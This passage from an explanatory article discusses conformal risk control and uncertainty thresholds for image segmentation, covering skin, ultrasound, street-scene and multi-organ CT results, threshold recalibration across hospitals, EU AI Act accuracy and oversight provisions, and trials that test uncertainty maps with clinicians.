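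A single threshold met the overall target on both datasets. But among errors away from the predicted outline, it missed an average of 31.8% on the skin images and 36.4% on the ultrasound images. Most errors lie along the outline, so they largely determine the overall figure. For example, if an image has 90 wrong pixels near the outline and 10 elsewhere, missing 3 of the first and 7 of the second means missing 10% of all errors but 70% of those away from the outline. A reviewer who follows the outline would probably notice the errors along it anyway, but is less likely to find a missed piece of tumour elsewhere.

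Separate thresholds for the two regions cut the missed share away from the outline to 19.3% and 20.9%. The average highlighted area grew by 1.6 percentage points of the image for skin and 4.9 for ultrasound. These average increases seem modest, but the system highlighted at least 23.5% of the image in one in twenty skin photographs and at least 38.5% in one in twenty ultrasound images.

Separate thresholds protect only the groups that someone has defined, and each group needs enough calibration images of its own. A hospital with six scans of children can't obtain a 10% guarantee for them, because that guarantee requires at least nine.

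### Path and obstacle pixels in Lisbon

*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, a 2026 paper, uses separate thresholds for each class in street scenes. Its images come from cameras on bicycles in Lisbon, and the three classes are path, obstacle and background. The system accepts a pixel's label only if its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are both below the thresholds for the predicted class. With a target error of 1%, the paper reports these results:

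| Network | Path pixels accepted | Error among them | Obstacle pixels accepted | Error among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 0.5% | 67.2% | 37.4% |
| Mask2Former | 93.4% | 1.3% | 93.3% | 65.0% |
| SegFormer | 99.2% | 98.0% | 89.1% | 0.6% |

All three networks labelled about 96% or more of pixels correctly, but each missed the target by a wide margin on one of the two classes. For a vehicle, it matters which class, because mistaking an obstacle for path is far more dangerous than the reverse.

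The exact error rates are doubtful, however. Elsewhere the paper gives DINOv2 a precision of 84% for obstacles, so 16% of the pixels it labelled as obstacles were wrong. If all of those were among the 67% that the system accepted, the error there would be 24%, but the paper reports 37%. SegFormer's 93% precision for path is also incompatible with the reported 98% error after the system accepted nearly every path pixel. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its results are weak evidence of how large the errors were, but they don't show that the system kept them to 1%.

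There are also three reasons to doubt that the guarantee holds. The method chooses the loosest threshold at which the error among accepted calibration pixels meets the target, but this error can rise as the threshold tightens. The method also appears to set the aleatoric and epistemic thresholds separately, which doesn't control the error among pixels that pass both. Finally, it treats pixels as the calibration units, although the number of separate bicycle rides would better measure the amount of evidence.

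Two other networks, YOLOv8 and SAM, produced most of the reference masks, and people checked only a subset, so some of the errors in the table may be due to wrong labels.

In an additional test on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, DINOv2 accepted 25% of person pixels at the same 1% target, and 8% of those were wrong. The paper recommends checking the risk for each class and each setting instead of inferring it from overall accuracy.

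### Taking a threshold to another hospital

Exchangeability usually fails when a model moves to another hospital, because the patients and scanners are different. In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) measured how such a move affects a guarantee and how many new scans it takes to restore it. They used an nnU-Net trained on AMOS, a collection of abdominal CT scans, and set a probability threshold for each of 12 organs so that the model would miss at most 10% of the organ's voxels on average.

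Their main method is stricter than conformal risk control. At least 90% of possible calibration samples must lead to a threshold whose true average loss meets the target. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to 163 scans from another collection, RAOS, which includes many patients after surgery. These are five of the 12 organs:

| Organ | Threshold | Voxels missed, AMOS | Voxels missed, RAOS |
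|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.892 | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| Right kidney | 0.741 | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Pancreas | 0.107 | 6.3% | 15.2% |
| Duodenum | 0.024 | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Left adrenal gland | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the 12 organs exceeded the target on RAOS. The adrenal gland looks perfect only because its threshold is zero, which labels every voxel in the scan as adrenal gland.

A similar effect can make a small calibration set look better than a large one. When Adhikary and colleagues calibrated on just 59 AMOS scans, the number of organs above the target on RAOS typically fell from seven to two. The method had lowered the thresholds to compensate for the smaller sample, so the masks missed less of each organ but included more voxels outside it. This would look like an improvement in an audit that reported only missed voxels.

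Recalibrating on scans from the new collection worked for some organs. Adhikary and colleagues called a threshold usable if it met the target and at least half of the marked voxels belonged to the organ. For the liver, spleen, stomach, bladder and both kidneys, the better of two strict methods needed 25 scans, while conformal risk control needed 10 to 15. The other six organs had no usable threshold with 25 scans under that strict method, and four still had none with up to 100.

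Conformal risk control needed fewer labelled scans than the strict method. With 25 scans, it kept the average loss below 10%, but for the worst organ, the loss still exceeded 10% on 17.4% of individual scans, compared with at most 1.0% for the strict method. A radiotherapy department would probably find the extra scans worth labelling, since the harm falls on individual patients. All the local scans came from one site, so these numbers may be too low for a hospital group with several scanners.

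The system that highlights likely errors had the same problem on skin images from another source. With its original thresholds, average losses exceeded the targets both near the outline and away from it. Recalibrating with 100 images from that source brought them back below the targets.

Once a system is in use, the share of scans it defers can serve as an alarm, because measuring it requires no reference segmentations. If the share jumps from 25% to 40% after a scanner upgrade, the hospital should label some new scans and repeat the test. A steady share does not rule out new errors, because a deferral rule based on uncertainty would accept images that a network gets confidently wrong, such as the slides on which networks mistook red blood cells for immune cells. Regular checks therefore need to include some randomly chosen scans that the system accepted.

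### What regulators require

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

The article doesn't mention uncertainty, confidence or calibration, though they could fall under the "other relevant performance metrics" for which the Commission is to encourage benchmarks. The article also suggests backup or fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness, and a backup that takes over when the main system is unreliable needs some signal of that unreliability. But a developer could state a Dice score of 0.90 in the instructions without stating how often the system makes errors with high confidence. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in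 the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions more generally.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limitations, notice unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Reliable uncertainty estimates would help with all of this, but the page only implies the need for them.

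These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027. For products that already fall under EU safety legislation, including medical devices, CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

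André and colleagues write that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals with their performance estimates when they submit AI-enabled medical devices. An interval from 0.88 to 0.92 around an average Dice score of 0.90 shows how precisely the company has measured the model's performance across patients, but not whether the model will report high uncertainty for a patient whose tumour it has missed.

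### Testing the person and the map together

Because of automation bias, it is risky to infer from pixel metrics alone that an uncertainty map will help clinicians. Even if the map's AUROC is 0.95, a bright area may help a radiologist find an error she would have overlooked, or a dark area may lead her to skip one she would have found without the map.

A team can test whether an uncertainty map helps clinicians by giving them some scans with the map and some without, in random order, and comparing the remaining errors and the time spent. The scans should include some on which the model is confidently wrong. The team should report those results separately because, in an overall average, faster work on ordinary scans could easily outweigh a few missed tumours. The number of clinicians also limits the conclusions. A trial in which three radiologists correct 1,000 outlines provides much less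 evidence about how a fourth would use the map than about how those three use it.
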